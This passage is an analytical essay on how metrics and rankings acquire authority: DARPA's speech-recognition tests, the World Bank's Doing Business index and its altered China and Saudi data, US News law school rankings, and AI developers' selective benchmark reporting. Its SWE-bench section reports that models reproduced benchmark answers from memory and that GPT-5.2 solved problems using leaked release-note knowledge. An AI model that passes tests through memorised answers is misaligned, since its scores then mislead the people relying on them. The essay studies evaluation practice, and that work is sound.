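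### Pierce's letter and Wayne's programme

In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs who often served on national scientific advisory boards, published a letter attacking speech recognition. He compared its researchers to "mad inventors" and "untrustworthy engineers", accused them of relying on glamour and deceit, and discouraged further funding (Campolo, 2025, *State-of-the-Art*). He was questioning whether outsiders could believe what the researchers said about their own results, so a better recogniser would not have been enough to answer him.

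Pierce's letter came at the end of the 1960s. During that decade the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had given AI laboratories millions of dollars, often without asking for timetables or justifications. The projects fell far short of their promises, and funders lost confidence in the 1970s. Orr and Kang use Pierce's words to describe the general attitude towards AI, though he was writing about speech recognition. His letter could hardly have caused the wider loss of funding, which the failed promises were enough to explain.

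Many government and industrial funders were still reluctant in the mid-1980s. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, proposed to get round their distrust with stricter evaluation. Under his 1986 speech programme, laboratories would receive money again, but they would have to take regular tests. The linguist Mark Liberman later called the arrangement the common task framework. It worked roughly as follows:

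1. The programme defined a task precisely enough for every laboratory to attempt the same thing, such as turning recorded sentences into text.
2. The laboratories developed their systems on the same data, which included the correct answers.
3. The organisers kept back other examples as a hidden test set.
4. Each system processed the test set, and a fixed rule compared its output with the correct answers and produced a score.
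5. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that was not competing, prepared the test data and ran the evaluation. Wayne judged progress by the scores.

One of the first datasets was TIMIT, named after Texas Instruments and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A prototype came out on CD-ROM in December 1988. It contained about five hours of speech, in which 630 people each read ten sentences, such as "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year."

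The hidden test set mattered because a system can do well on familiar examples by memorising them. Hidden data also makes it possible to calculate how far a score can be trusted. If a test has 10,000 independent items, each marked right or wrong, Hoeffding's inequality gives at least a 95% chance that a system's score lies within about 1.4 percentage points of its true accuracy. If a thousand finished systems take the same test, there is still at least a 95% chance that every score lies within about 2.3 points of that system's true accuracy, so one test can serve many laboratories. But, as Hardt and Recht explain, the guarantee fails once designers use their test results to improve their systems, because the systems then depend on the test.

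### From complaint to habit

Some researchers hated the programme. The computational linguist Kenneth Church recalled complaints that it was like being back in first grade, told exactly what to do and then tested again and again. Officials at other agencies had a different objection, expressed in remarks such as "You can not turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure."

Yet Church also recalled that researchers who had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour on data they had set aside. Liberman compared the cycle of training and testing to gambling and called it addictive. Some laboratories joined the evaluations without DARPA funding. In 1992, DARPA and NIST started the Text Retrieval Conference, an annual series of workshops built around common language tasks.

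Hourly testing is weak evidence that researchers had accepted DARPA's right to judge them, since anyone building a system can use a quick score. The unfunded laboratories' participation is better evidence, because they could have stayed away, but they too may have come for the data and the comparison with rivals. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began sharing a collection of machine-learning datasets over the internet. Hardt and Recht quote a colleague's recollection that researchers adopted it quickly because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier ones. Aha had no grants to give out, so shared tests could evidently spread through convenience alone.

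### Who gained standing

The most obvious benefit, money, went to the researchers. Church credited Wayne's design with making the project "glamour-and-deceit-proof", which answered Pierce in his own words. Church thought this allowed funding to start, and that measurable progress allowed it to continue. If he is right, DARPA trusted the procedure before it had produced any good scores. The researchers regained credibility through the metric, but mostly as the people it measured, and they gave up some freedom to choose what to work on.

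Wayne had power over the laboratories before the first test, because he managed the money. He later gained a reputation too. Church published a tribute to him in 2018, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan write in *Datasets* that many people now credit his programme with starting a revolution in speech recognition. That reputation probably comes mostly from the tests, but it doesn't show that anyone accepted his right to judge. It also isn't clear that the idea for the tests was his alone. Raji and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, describe Fred Jelinek of IBM as a driving force behind the method from the mid-1980s, and say it spread through DARPA's sponsorship and IBM's data.

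NIST was probably accepted at first because it was already the government's standards institute and had no system in the contest. Highleyman, by contrast, was developing his own recognition methods when he published the poor result for Bledsoe's. But NIST was neutral only between the laboratories. It was working with DARPA, which funded them, so a researcher who thought DARPA had chosen the wrong task would have had little reason to see NIST as neutral. NIST's part in the 1992 conference suggests that running the speech tests brought it further work, though DARPA was again a partner, so the tests may not have been the reason.

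### Funders' trust or peace among researchers

Orr and Kang think the tests mainly repaired relations with funders. Highleyman's data had helped specialists compare methods, whereas officials who knew little about speech recognition could understand Wayne's scores. They no longer had to take an engineer's word that a project was on track. In Orr and Kang's view, this made important funding decisions depend on numbers rather than people's judgment.

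Campolo grants that distrust from outside the field came first, as it had for Porter's Army engineers, but gives more weight to disputes within it. AI researchers had argued for decades about theory, including whether to program machines with explicit symbols and rules or to train neural networks. A shared score let them set these arguments aside and work on improving their results. They could accept that a rival's system had scored higher without conceding that the rival's theory was right.

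The two accounts explain different stages. Funding returned while many researchers still resented the tests, which fits Orr and Kang's explanation of how the programme began. Campolo's account better explains why researchers kept testing when no official was asking them to. But by 1995 critics were complaining that Aha's collection encouraged dull papers that made small changes to existing methods and reported small improvements.

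Both accounts depend heavily on Church and Liberman, who admired the programme. Liberman and Wayne later wrote about its history. People looking back on a success may remember the early distrust as more neatly resolved than it was. The remark about water and gasoline shows that some agencies remained unconvinced even as DARPA started paying.

### Did the method earn its authority?

Defenders of benchmarks say the method deserves its authority because it worked. The statistician David Donoho observed in 2017 that the fields where machine learning had succeeded were essentially those that applied the common task method systematically. Narayanan (2024) notes in *Pre-read* that Donoho also thought statistics courses neglected the method more than any other idea from machine learning. Recht argues in *Benchmarking Culture* that evaluation is machine learning's only foundation. He credits a competition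 based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the field's adoption of neural networks.

Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks more fully in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts most of the criticisms of them, including that they give large technology companies an advantage. But he argues that anyone who believes AI has made real progress must also believe that benchmarks have in some sense worked, because the field has advanced mainly through competition over scores.

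Donoho's observation suggests, but cannot prove, that the tests caused the success. Tasks with clear right answers are easier to test and may also be easier to make progress on. Computers also became much faster over the same decades. If "success" means higher benchmark scores, the argument is nearly circular.

Hardt has better evidence from a dataset called ImageNot, which researchers built to match ImageNet in size but differ from it as much as possible in other ways. They filled it with noisy material from the web and trained the main ImageNet-era systems on it from scratch. Accuracy often changes from one dataset to another, but the systems ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, even though developers had spent years tuning them to ImageNet's public test. The top systems were also better at classifying images outside ImageNet. Hardt does not claim that rankings on today's language-model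 benchmarks are as stable. In rankings that combine many tasks, adding a few weak models can change the order at the top.

The ImageNot result gives people a good reason to trust a ranking of image classifiers, but much less reason to trust whoever decided what the classifiers should recognise. The ImageNet competition used 1,000 categories, of which 118 were breeds of dog and only three were kinds of people: grooms, baseball players and scuba divers. According to *Datasets*, the reasons for this exact selection are not entirely clear.

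TIMIT's makers also made choices about speakers that did not show in a system's score. About 70% of the speakers were men and 92% were white, and most worked for Texas Instruments. The makers recorded a few people with foreign accents or speech abnormalities but left them off the CD-ROM. A laboratory could therefore improve its score without making its system any better at understanding those people. Early speech recognisers had marked demographic and racial biases.

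Progress on a task can also matter less than its definer expected. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million for a system that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. A team won in 2009, but Netflix never used the full winning system because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. By then the company was also streaming films and cared more about what customers watched than how they rated it. Similarly, DARPA could use its scores to tell which laboratory was best at transcribing speech, but not whether transcription was the best use of its money.

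## Doing Business and law school rankings

DARPA paid most of the speech laboratories that took its tests. The World Bank lends to many governments but has no explicit mandate over how they regulate business, and the American magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has no official standing in legal education. Governments still reorganised their work to move up the Bank's ranking of countries by ease of doing business, and deans did the same to move up the magazine's ranking of law schools.

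### How a country got its rank

The Bank's index grew out of a 2002 paper in which the economist Simeon Djankov and three colleagues compared the legal steps for starting a company in 85 countries. The Bank began posting similar data online, listed the best and worst countries in 2005, and ranked them all in 2006, as Doshi, Kelley and Simmons recount in *The Power of Ranking* (2019). In 2005, Bank staff wrote that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win," and that a single rank would create pressure to reform because politicians and journalists could easily understand it.

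The index eventually covered 190 countries and combined ten sets of indicators, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*. In its later editions, the Bank built a country's score as follows:

1. It asked local lawyers, accountants and other specialists what the law required of a standard imaginary company in the country's largest business city. For a few very large countries, it averaged two cities.
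2. It put each answer, such as the number of days needed to start a company, on a scale from 0 to 100, using fixed best and worst values: score = 100 × (worst − country's value) ÷ (worst − best).
3. It averaged these scores within each topic, then averaged the ten topics with equal weight.
4. It ranked countries by the result.

Doing Business scored the time needed to start a company on a scale from half a day (best) to 100 days (worst). A country that cut the time from 27 days to 1 would raise that score from about 73 to 99.5. But time made up only a quarter of the score for one of ten topics, so the overall score would rise by about 0.65 points. Even that could change a country's rank, because many countries had nearly equal scores. In the 2018 edition, less than a point separated 85th place from 78th.

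With few exceptions, a country's score rose when it made a rule quicker or cheaper to comply with, whether or not the rule did any good. The Bank had set out to measure the burden of regulation from a private firm's point of view, and it did not count the benefits to everyone else.

### Reforms aimed at the ranking

Governments openly said they wanted to rise in the Doing Business ranking. King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia said in 2006 that he wanted his country in the top ten by 2010. Doshi and colleagues found 51 English-language news stories from 2016 in which senior officials from 26 countries discussed the index. In half of those countries, officials had publicly committed to reaching a particular rank.

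More than 50 governments had committees that used the Doing Business index to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, countries with these committees averaged 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places, while other countries averaged 1.2 and fell 13. Countries with committees also gained nearly twice as many places per reform, which suggests that they picked reforms for their effect on the ranking. But a government eager to climb would probably have reformed even without a committee, so the committees may reflect ambition rather than cause the reforms.

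As a harder test, Doshi and colleagues examined whether reform sped up after the Bank introduced its full ranking in 2006. They tracked the number of procedures, the days, the cost and the minimum capital needed to start a company in 134 countries. All four were lower after 2006, even after allowing for economic growth, World Bank loans and other differences, but they had already been falling. Once the analysis allowed for a steady downward trend, only cost and procedures still showed a drop, of about 5% and 2%, and neither result was statistically significant at the conventional level. The Bank had introduced its data, lists and full ranking gradually, which would make any sudden change harder to detect. Taken alone, these results are weak evidence that the ranking caused reform.

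The same researchers also ran an experiment on 150 American investment professionals. Everyone read the same growth, inflation, unemployment and income figures for an unnamed emerging economy based on India. One group saw only these figures, another also learned that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, and a third learned that it ranked 130th. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend investing there on a seven-point scale. Those told it ranked 30th answered 1.1 points higher than those told it ranked 130th. The group with no ranking answered about a point higher than the 130th group but barely differed from the 30th group, so the bad rank put investors off while the good one did little to attract them. The investors had only a few facts to go on, so the rank probably influenced them more than it would in a real decision.

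India shows how far a government would go to raise its rank. During his campaign, Narendra Modi blamed his opponents for the country's poor rank, and as prime minister he promised to lift it from 130th to 50th, and later to 30th. About a month after he announced the effort, officials proposed 46 changes that matched the Bank's indicators almost exactly. His government then worked with the Bank to rank India's own states. When India rose thirty places in one year, the Bank's chief executive attended Modi's celebratory speech.

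This influence came partly from the Bank's existing reputation. Other organisations were already comparing countries' business climates, but Doshi and colleagues counted more media mentions of the Bank's index between 2010 and 2017 than of seven similar measures combined. Still, the Bank's decades of lending had not led prime ministers to announce target ranks. The index extended the Bank's influence into an area where it had little formal authority.

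### Complaints about the method

The method drew criticism for years. In 2011 Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the Bank's figures, which described what the law required, with what firms reported in the Bank's own surveys. Firms in some low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in higher-ranked ones. Trade unions and the International Labour Organization objected that countries could gain points by weakening protections for workers, and the Bank eventually took the labour indicators out of the index. After pressure from China, a review panel recommended in 2013 that the Bank drop the overall ranking, but the Bank kept it.

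In January 2018 Paul Romer, the Bank's chief economist, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the Bank had manipulated the rankings to undermine Chile's socialist government. He soon retracted the claim and resigned. Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, thought his conspiracy theory probably wasn't credible, but they didn't trust the numbers either. The Bank still published two more editions. The Center for Global Development's *Data Manipulation Scandal Could Topple Heads* later said the concerns about Chile's figures were well founded and applied to India's too.

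### The altered data

By the time Romer spoke, Bank staff had altered China's score. In 2017 the Bank was negotiating with its member countries for more capital, and Chinese officials had repeatedly complained that China's rank of 78th did not reflect its reforms. That October, a draft of the next edition put China at 85th. The Bank later hired lawyers at the firm WilmerHale to investigate, and they reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. Their report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), reconstructs how staff changed the score.

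A manager had already approved the draft for printing when aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked how China could do better. Staff calculated that adding Hong Kong's data would lift China to 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, the chief executive, ruled that out for political reasons. Staff then considered counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai on each measure, but applying the same rule elsewhere would have raised other countries too. A small group then looked for individual answers that someone could reasonably question and changed three, including one assessing a Chinese law on loans, about which experts disagreed. China's score rose by nearly a point, and the Bank published its rank as 78th.

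For the 2020 edition, Djankov, by then a senior manager at the Bank, told staff to find a way to remove Jordan from the top of a list of the most improved countries. After confirming that Jordan's data were correct, the staff altered Saudi Arabia's data to move that country ahead of Jordan. He also had them disregard three reforms in Azerbaijan that the team had checked and accepted. He said he suspected the Azerbaijani government of influencing the people who supplied its data.

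The Bank was also selling advice to governments, including Saudi Arabia's, on matters its index measured. The investigators warned that this could look like "a pay-to-play scheme". They found no proof that Kim had personally ordered improper changes. Georgieva, who had become head of the International Monetary Fund, said in a statement quoted by niepelt.ch (*World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*) that she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her. The Fund's board reviewed the matter and kept her in the job.

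The World Bank had already paused publication in August 2020, when its *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020) announced an audit and promised to correct the affected countries' data. On 16 September 2021 the Bank released the lawyers' report and ended the index. Its announcement began by saying that trust in its research was "vital" (World Bank, 2021).

By Beetham's standard, the index's legitimacy was flawed from October 2017, years before the public learned how the Bank had altered China's score.

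### What the Bank lost

The Bank lost a very successful product. The index's website had nearly five million visitors in 2017, and other widely used indexes, including the World Economic Forum's and the Heritage Foundation's, took some of their data from it. Opponents celebrated the announcement as a victory for civil society, but the Bretton Woods Project's *Global civil society achieves significant victory* (2021) warned that the Bank's stated commitments would temper the celebration. The Bank had already said it would develop a new way to assess countries' business climates.

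The successor, Business Ready, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. The Bank scores each economy from 0 to 100 on its regulations, its public services, and how efficiently firms can deal with both in practice. It surveys firms as well as experts, which partly addresses the complaint that law and practice differ. Labour is a topic again. The Bank also publishes the underlying data, as the investigators had suggested for the old index. But it does not combine the scores into one overall ranking.

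So the Bank gave up the league table but continued to assess countries. It also kept publishing *Women, Business and the Law*, a spin-off from Doing Business that scores countries on how their laws treat women. The scandal evidently did not persuade governments that the Bank should stop measuring them. Their continued cooperation could show respect for its right to judge, but many of them also borrow from the Bank, and few would want to offend a lender by refusing to answer its questionnaire.

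The Bank may have lost more influence than it seems by giving up the overall rank. When China wanted the ranking removed, the economist Steve Hanke replied that removing it would destroy the report's usefulness as a policy tool. If he was right, presidents will be less likely to promise a better score on "operational efficiency" than a place in the top thirty.

### US News and the law schools

US News had much less authority to begin with. It started ranking law schools in the late 1980s. For many years 40% of a school's score came from surveys that asked academics, lawyers and judges to rate its reputation. The rest came from students' grades and admissions-test scores, graduates' success in finding work, and the school's resources.

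The sociologist Michael Sauder says law schools did not take the rankings seriously until the mid-1990s, according to the Obermann Center (2013) at the University of Iowa. He and Wendy Espeland began studying the rankings' effects in 2003, and within ten years they had conducted about 170 interviews with administrators, teachers, students and others in American legal education. They presented their argument in a 2007 article, *Rankings and Reactivity*, and a 2016 book, *Engines of Anxiety*.

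Espeland and Sauder traced reactivity, the change in behaviour that measurement causes, partly to commensuration, which made schools with very different aims compete on one scale. They also described a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a difference that meant little when US News first published it can become real. If two schools are about equally good but a trivial difference in score puts one a few places lower, some strong applicants will choose the other. The lower-ranked school's average test score then falls, which lowers its rank the next year. Reputation surveys can widen the gap, because few people know much about nearly 200 law schools, and some respondents will rely on last year's ranking.

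*Do Rankings Matter?*, by Sauder and Lancaster, tested part of this argument with admissions data and found that rankings affected the decisions of both applicants and schools. The interviews are better evidence of how people understood the pressure than of its size. A school's reputation may also stay the same for years because the people who rate it are right.

Deans responded to the rankings in many ways. Some moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high test scores. When US News counted only full-time students' test scores, some schools admitted applicants with lower scores to part-time programmes. Others gave unemployed graduates temporary jobs, which raised the employment rate, or accepted more transfer students, whose scores did not count. In 2011 two schools, Villanova and Illinois, admitted to reporting false admissions data. Doshi and colleagues looked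 for gaming by governments and found no systematic evidence of it, perhaps because the Bank's specialists supplied much of the Doing Business data, while law schools supplied much of their own.

Many of the people Espeland and Sauder interviewed thought the rankings were a poor measure of a school, but followed them because applicants, employers, alumni and university presidents did.

### The boycott

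In November 2022 Yale Law School, which US News had ranked first for decades, announced that it would stop supplying data to the magazine. Its dean, Heather Gerken, objected that the formula discouraged schools from supporting public-interest careers and giving aid to the students who needed it most. Harvard withdrew the same day, and dozens of other schools followed, including most of the highest-ranked ones.

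US News ranked the schools without their help, using the figures on admissions, employment and examination results that the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, already required them to publish. After talking to more than 100 deans and other representatives, the magazine cut the combined weight of the reputation surveys from 40% to 25% and more than doubled the weight on graduates' employment. It also began to give full credit for jobs in fellowships that schools funded themselves, as Yale had wanted. It then postponed publication because schools had so many questions about the data. In the new ranking, published in May 2023, Yale was still first, tied with Stanford.

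The boycott therefore changed the formula, but US News still wrote it. The magazine also made its ranking harder to boycott by relying more on public data.

### How critics help a ranker

*The discursive resilience of university rankings* (Hamann and Ringel, 2023) offers an explanation for this kind of survival. It distinguishes complaints about the harm that rankings do from complaints about how rankers calculate them. Rankers sometimes respond defensively, but they can also reply confidently and invite critics to help improve the method. Critics who accept leave the ranker in charge, as do the critics in Espeland and Stevens's account who ask only for different weights.

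Hamann and Ringel call the result "discursive resilience", an ability to survive in a hostile environment by engaging productively with critics. In LSE's *University Rankings and Their Critics* (2023), they point to conferences and workshops where rankers and higher-education researchers meet. They do not think rankers are tricking anyone or that the researchers have sold out. Their study was exploratory, and Academica's *Ongoing criticism and response leads to “discursive resilience” of university rankings* calls the conclusion tentative.

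When Yale protested against the US News ranking, Gerken complained mainly about the harm rankings do to legal education. US News could answer part of that complaint by changing how it counted fellowships, so the dispute became one about weights, which the magazine itself decided. In February 2023, before the new ranking appeared, Hamann and Ringel had argued that withdrawals gave rankers an opportunity to become more resilient.

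A simpler explanation is that the US News ranking survived because applicants kept using it. It might have survived even if US News had changed nothing. The World Bank rejected the 2013 panel's main recommendation, and governments kept announcing target ranks. Answering critics may make a ranking easier to defend, but neither case shows that it is necessary while people keep using the ranking.

Doing Business shows a limit to the theory. Critics of a formula can propose a better one, but reweighting the index could not resolve the charge that managers had changed China's data to please its government. The Bank had also commissioned an outside review of its method, which it published four days after ending the index. By then, better indicators would not have helped, because readers could not know whether the Bank would report them honestly.

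Even so, the index could have been saved after the misconduct. The investigators recommended written procedures, independent audits and protection for staff, and did not call for its abolition. The Bank may have given it up more readily because it had other work to protect, including its lending and the rest of its research. By contrast, rankings had become the main business of US News, which kept publishing them after its printed magazine ended.

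The method had also made the misconduct easier. Staff had to interpret a law to answer several of the questions, and many of the team's rules were unwritten customs. Employees told the investigators that a late change to one indicator had broken Bank policy, but none could produce a written rule against it. The Bank's numbers looked impartial, like those of Porter's engineers, but managers could still use their discretion to choose the result.

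### Following a ranking without accepting it

Governments and law schools have both complied with rankings without accepting the ranker as legitimate. China sought a better rank while pressing the World Bank to stop ranking countries altogether. Modi said India needed to reassure investors, which would be a reason to seek a better rank even if he thought the ranking absurd. Rahul Gandhi, his main opponent, complained that the government was listening to outsiders instead of asking Indians whether business had become easier for them.

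People can keep complying with a ranking just because they think others trust it. A dean who thinks that applicants trust US News has to care about its ranking, and so does an applicant who thinks that employers trust it, even if the employers privately consider it nonsense. None of them needs to think that the magazine has any right to rank law schools.

People who rely on rankings but are not ranked themselves, such as investors and applicants, are the most likely to accept a ranker's right to judge. But the evidence about them mostly concerns how they respond to the numbers, not whether they accept the ranker's authority. In the experiment by Doshi and colleagues, every investor who saw a rank saw one from the same index, so the results cannot separate the effect of the rank from the effect of the Bank's reputation. Showing some investors the same rank from an unknown publisher would have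 helped separate the two. If those investors had reacted just as strongly, the Bank's reputation could not explain their response.

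## Benchmarks in AI companies' model announcements

An AI company announcing a model decides which tests to mention, runs many of them itself, and publishes the results in a blog post, often before most customers can try the model. Law schools had much less choice in how they were measured, because US News ranked them all with one formula and deans could not pick another.

### What a developer gains by choosing

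Suppose two companies have equally good models, and the models are equally likely to come first on each of 20 tests. Each company wants to announce that its model leads on five of them. There is about a 99% chance that both can do so truthfully. Neither has to cheat or use a bad test, but a reader who sees only one announcement will think that company is ahead.

A company also chooses the settings for its own model, the rivals to compare it with, and the tests to mention first. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the opening paragraph of the announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave three test scores, all of at least 98%. The tables at the end included some tests on which Astra lost. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65%, a result the opening paragraph did not mention.

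Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that topping a leaderboard can help a company win customers and sometimes hire engineers and researchers. As Grill argued, these gains go to the company that takes the test. The people who wrote the test may get only a mention in a table.

### 231 benchmarks in a year

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on which benchmarks companies choose to report. It covers 139 models released in 2025 by 11 developers, seven of them Western, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and four Chinese, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. The researchers recorded every benchmark mentioned in the models' announcements. They found 231 different benchmarks across 112 of the models. The announcements for the other 27 mentioned none.

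Most of the benchmarks (146, or 63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 of them appeared in a single release. The most frequent, AIME 2025, comes from a mathematics competition for American school students and appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most frequent appeared in about a quarter and the fifteenth in 16%. A customer comparing two models from different companies would often have found few tests in common.

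Developers also disagreed about what the shared tests measured, and a company can change what a score appears to show by relabelling the test. LiveCodeBench's makers describe it as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between releases.

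The people who write these benchmarks increasingly work in industry. Baack and colleagues looked up the affiliations of the benchmarks' authors:

| Benchmarks used by | Authors in industry | Authors in academia |
|---|---|---|
| All developers | 43.9% | 39.0% |
| All developers, benchmarks from 2025 only | 49.3% | 33.0% |
| Western developers | 52.3% | 38.2% |
| Western developers, benchmarks from 2025 only | 64.5% | 27.9% |
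| Chinese developers | 42.6% | 42.8% |
| Chinese developers, benchmarks from 2025 only | 46.2% | 45.4% |

Another 10.1% of the authors worked for non-profit organisations and 0.4% for governments. In 36 cases, a developer announced its model with a test it had wholly or partly written. OpenAI did this with ten tests. A company that does this both defines the test and is judged by it, so the test can't gain legitimacy from the company being independent of the result.

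Criticism of a benchmark seems to have had little effect on its use. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it checked in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the exam's appearances in the announcements came after that report. None of the 231 benchmarks tested for bias or safety problems, although developers often report such tests in model cards, the longer technical documents that accompany a release.

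Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks largely as "narrative devices" to tell a story of progress. Their figures show that companies chose benchmarks inconsistently, but the researchers did not study how anyone inside a company made those choices. Some of the variety has legitimate reasons, since the releases included models for images, audio and video as well as text, and a developer with an unusual product needs tests that others don't.

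The study also covers only one year, so it cannot show how announcements have changed. The trend towards industry comes from the publication dates of benchmarks that companies were using in 2025. The study's percentages count authors, so a test with hundreds of contributors has far more weight than a test with three. One researcher sorted the benchmarks into categories, though the other two reviewed the results. The study mistakenly counts SWE-bench Verified, a programming test that OpenAI released in August 2024, as a 2025 benchmark, which may have slightly affected the figures for new tests. Baack and Buschek are independent researchers. Bohacek, who is at Stanford University, disclosed in the paper that he used to work for Google DeepMind, part of one of the companies in the study.

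### Weak tests and sceptical users

Going back to tests written by academics would not ensure that companies use valid ones. *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean and colleagues, reviewed benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Many lacked an agreed definition or any evidence of validity, even though most of these had passed peer review. The review did not measure how widely anyone used these benchmarks. Baack and colleagues measured use, but examined validity closely for only five tests. Together, the two studies suggest that companies choose freely from tests that often lack evidence of what they measure.

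How much these scores matter depends partly on whether people believe them. For *More than Marketing* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or had decided not to, including academic and industry researchers, policy analysts, and people who developed or managed products. Most were comfortable using scores to compare models. Academics generally thought public benchmarks were good enough to track research progress, but people in product and policy work often found them inadequate for important decisions. A low score could stop a company from using a model, but companies didn't necessarily adopt models that scored well. Many of these practitioners also ran other checks or built their own tests.

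The product managers used the score to shorten a list and then judged for themselves, which is some of the best evidence that audiences don't simply defer to the number. But 19 people, recruited partly through professional networks and each other's recommendations, cannot represent everyone who buys AI. Hardy and colleagues also chose people who worked with AI models. Journalists and investors have less opportunity to build private tests and may rely more on published ones.

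Researchers are a more promising audience for anyone who wants influence. The interviews suggested that in research a benchmark's existence can be enough to make a subfield grow. Some of those who define metrics are counting on this. *Devising ML Metrics*, from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, tells researchers that to influence the field, "we must define the metrics". It advises them to report a single average even when a test has very different parts, because people are more likely to use a test that gives a single number. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, helped create MMLU and MATH, both among the 15 most popular benchmarks in 2025. His advice clearly shows an intention to steer research, but researchers who use MMLU don't necessarily accept the Center as a judge of anything else.

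### SWE-bench becomes OpenAI's test

SWE-bench began with academics and ended up largely in the hands of a company whose models took it. Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and five colleagues published it in 2023. They collected real problems from 12 open-source projects written in the Python programming language. Each problem works as follows:

1. The model receives a report of a fault and the project's code from before anyone fixed it.
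2. It writes a change to the code.
3. The testers run some checks that failed before the original human fix and passed afterwards, and others that passed both times.
4. The model gets credit only if its change passes all the checks, which it cannot see.

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tracks dangerous capabilities, but found that some problems were hard or impossible to solve fairly, so the test understated models' abilities. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that the company recruited 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the problems. Three developers checked each problem, and a serious objection from any of them was enough to remove it. They rejected 68.3%. OpenAI then worked with the benchmark's creators to release a set of 500 approved problems, which it declared a replacement for the original test.

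OpenAI's own GPT-4o benefited, with its best score rising from 16% on the original test to 33.2% on the Verified version. OpenAI said it had not just picked easier problems, because scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible ones. The company also published all its reviewers' judgements so that others could check them.

Other developers adopted the new version. Baack and colleagues ranked it seventh among all benchmarks in 2025 model announcements, and fourth among those in announcements of closed models. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI began to doubt the test.

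OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its older models had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In one, the checks required a function called "get_annotation", but the instructions never mentioned that name, so a programmer who fixed the bug correctly but called the function something else would fail. If nobody could fairly solve any of the 82, a perfect programmer would score about 84% on the whole benchmark, three points above the best model. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems, which may also have faults.

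The company also found that models had seen some of the answers. For each problem, it had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. Google's model did so for one problem when GPT-5 gave it only an identification number. OpenAI had predicted this in 2024, because the problems came from public websites that developers use to train models.

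OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI with 731 public problems in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes developers moving to the new test, and the Center switched its own public dashboard. But the Center said the reason for the move was that models were approaching the limit of older tests, so it might have happened without OpenAI's advice.

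OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after about five months. It had checked whether models remembered the answers before it endorsed the test, but it examined the quality of the problems in similar depth only afterwards. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher had found 200 faulty problems, and a separate review by engineers had found 249. Some checks rejected good solutions, as before, while others could pass an incomplete fix. By July, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and it was hard to know how much of the increase reflected real improvement.

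### Why OpenAI could retire the test

OpenAI could leave SWE-bench Verified out of its next model announcement without anyone's permission, even though it was one of the companies whose announcements had made the test important. No one had appointed OpenAI to decide when the benchmark was finished, and its decision did not bind other developers, who could keep using the problems because they stayed online.

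OpenAI also had money and computing power that few academics could match. It could run a model 64 times on every problem and pay engineers to study the failures. In Grill's terms, it began with infrastructure authority and acquired much of the design authority when it made the Verified version. This was easier because the original test was open, so anyone could copy the problems, discard the bad ones and publish a new edition. The test's creators could not have stopped a wealthy company from doing so, but they chose to help. Two of them, Jimenez and Yang, are credited as authors on the 2024 announcement, while the February 2026 post that withdrew support for the test names only OpenAI as its author.

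OpenAI also gave reasons that other people could check. Even a rival that distrusted the company could read the faulty problems and see that a correct answer would fail. So when other developers dropped the test, they may have been accepting OpenAI's evidence rather than its right to decide. The case would be stronger evidence of OpenAI's authority if the company had withdrawn the test without explanation and others had followed.

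The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggested that OpenAI might have a strategic motive for this. A test whose answers have leaked can inflate rivals' scores, especially those of open-model developers, and retiring it would remove their advantage. The suggestion is reasonable, but OpenAI's evidence also counted against its own model. The company reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that were almost impossible without inside knowledge, and that the model had relied on its knowledge of a project's release notes for at least one of them.

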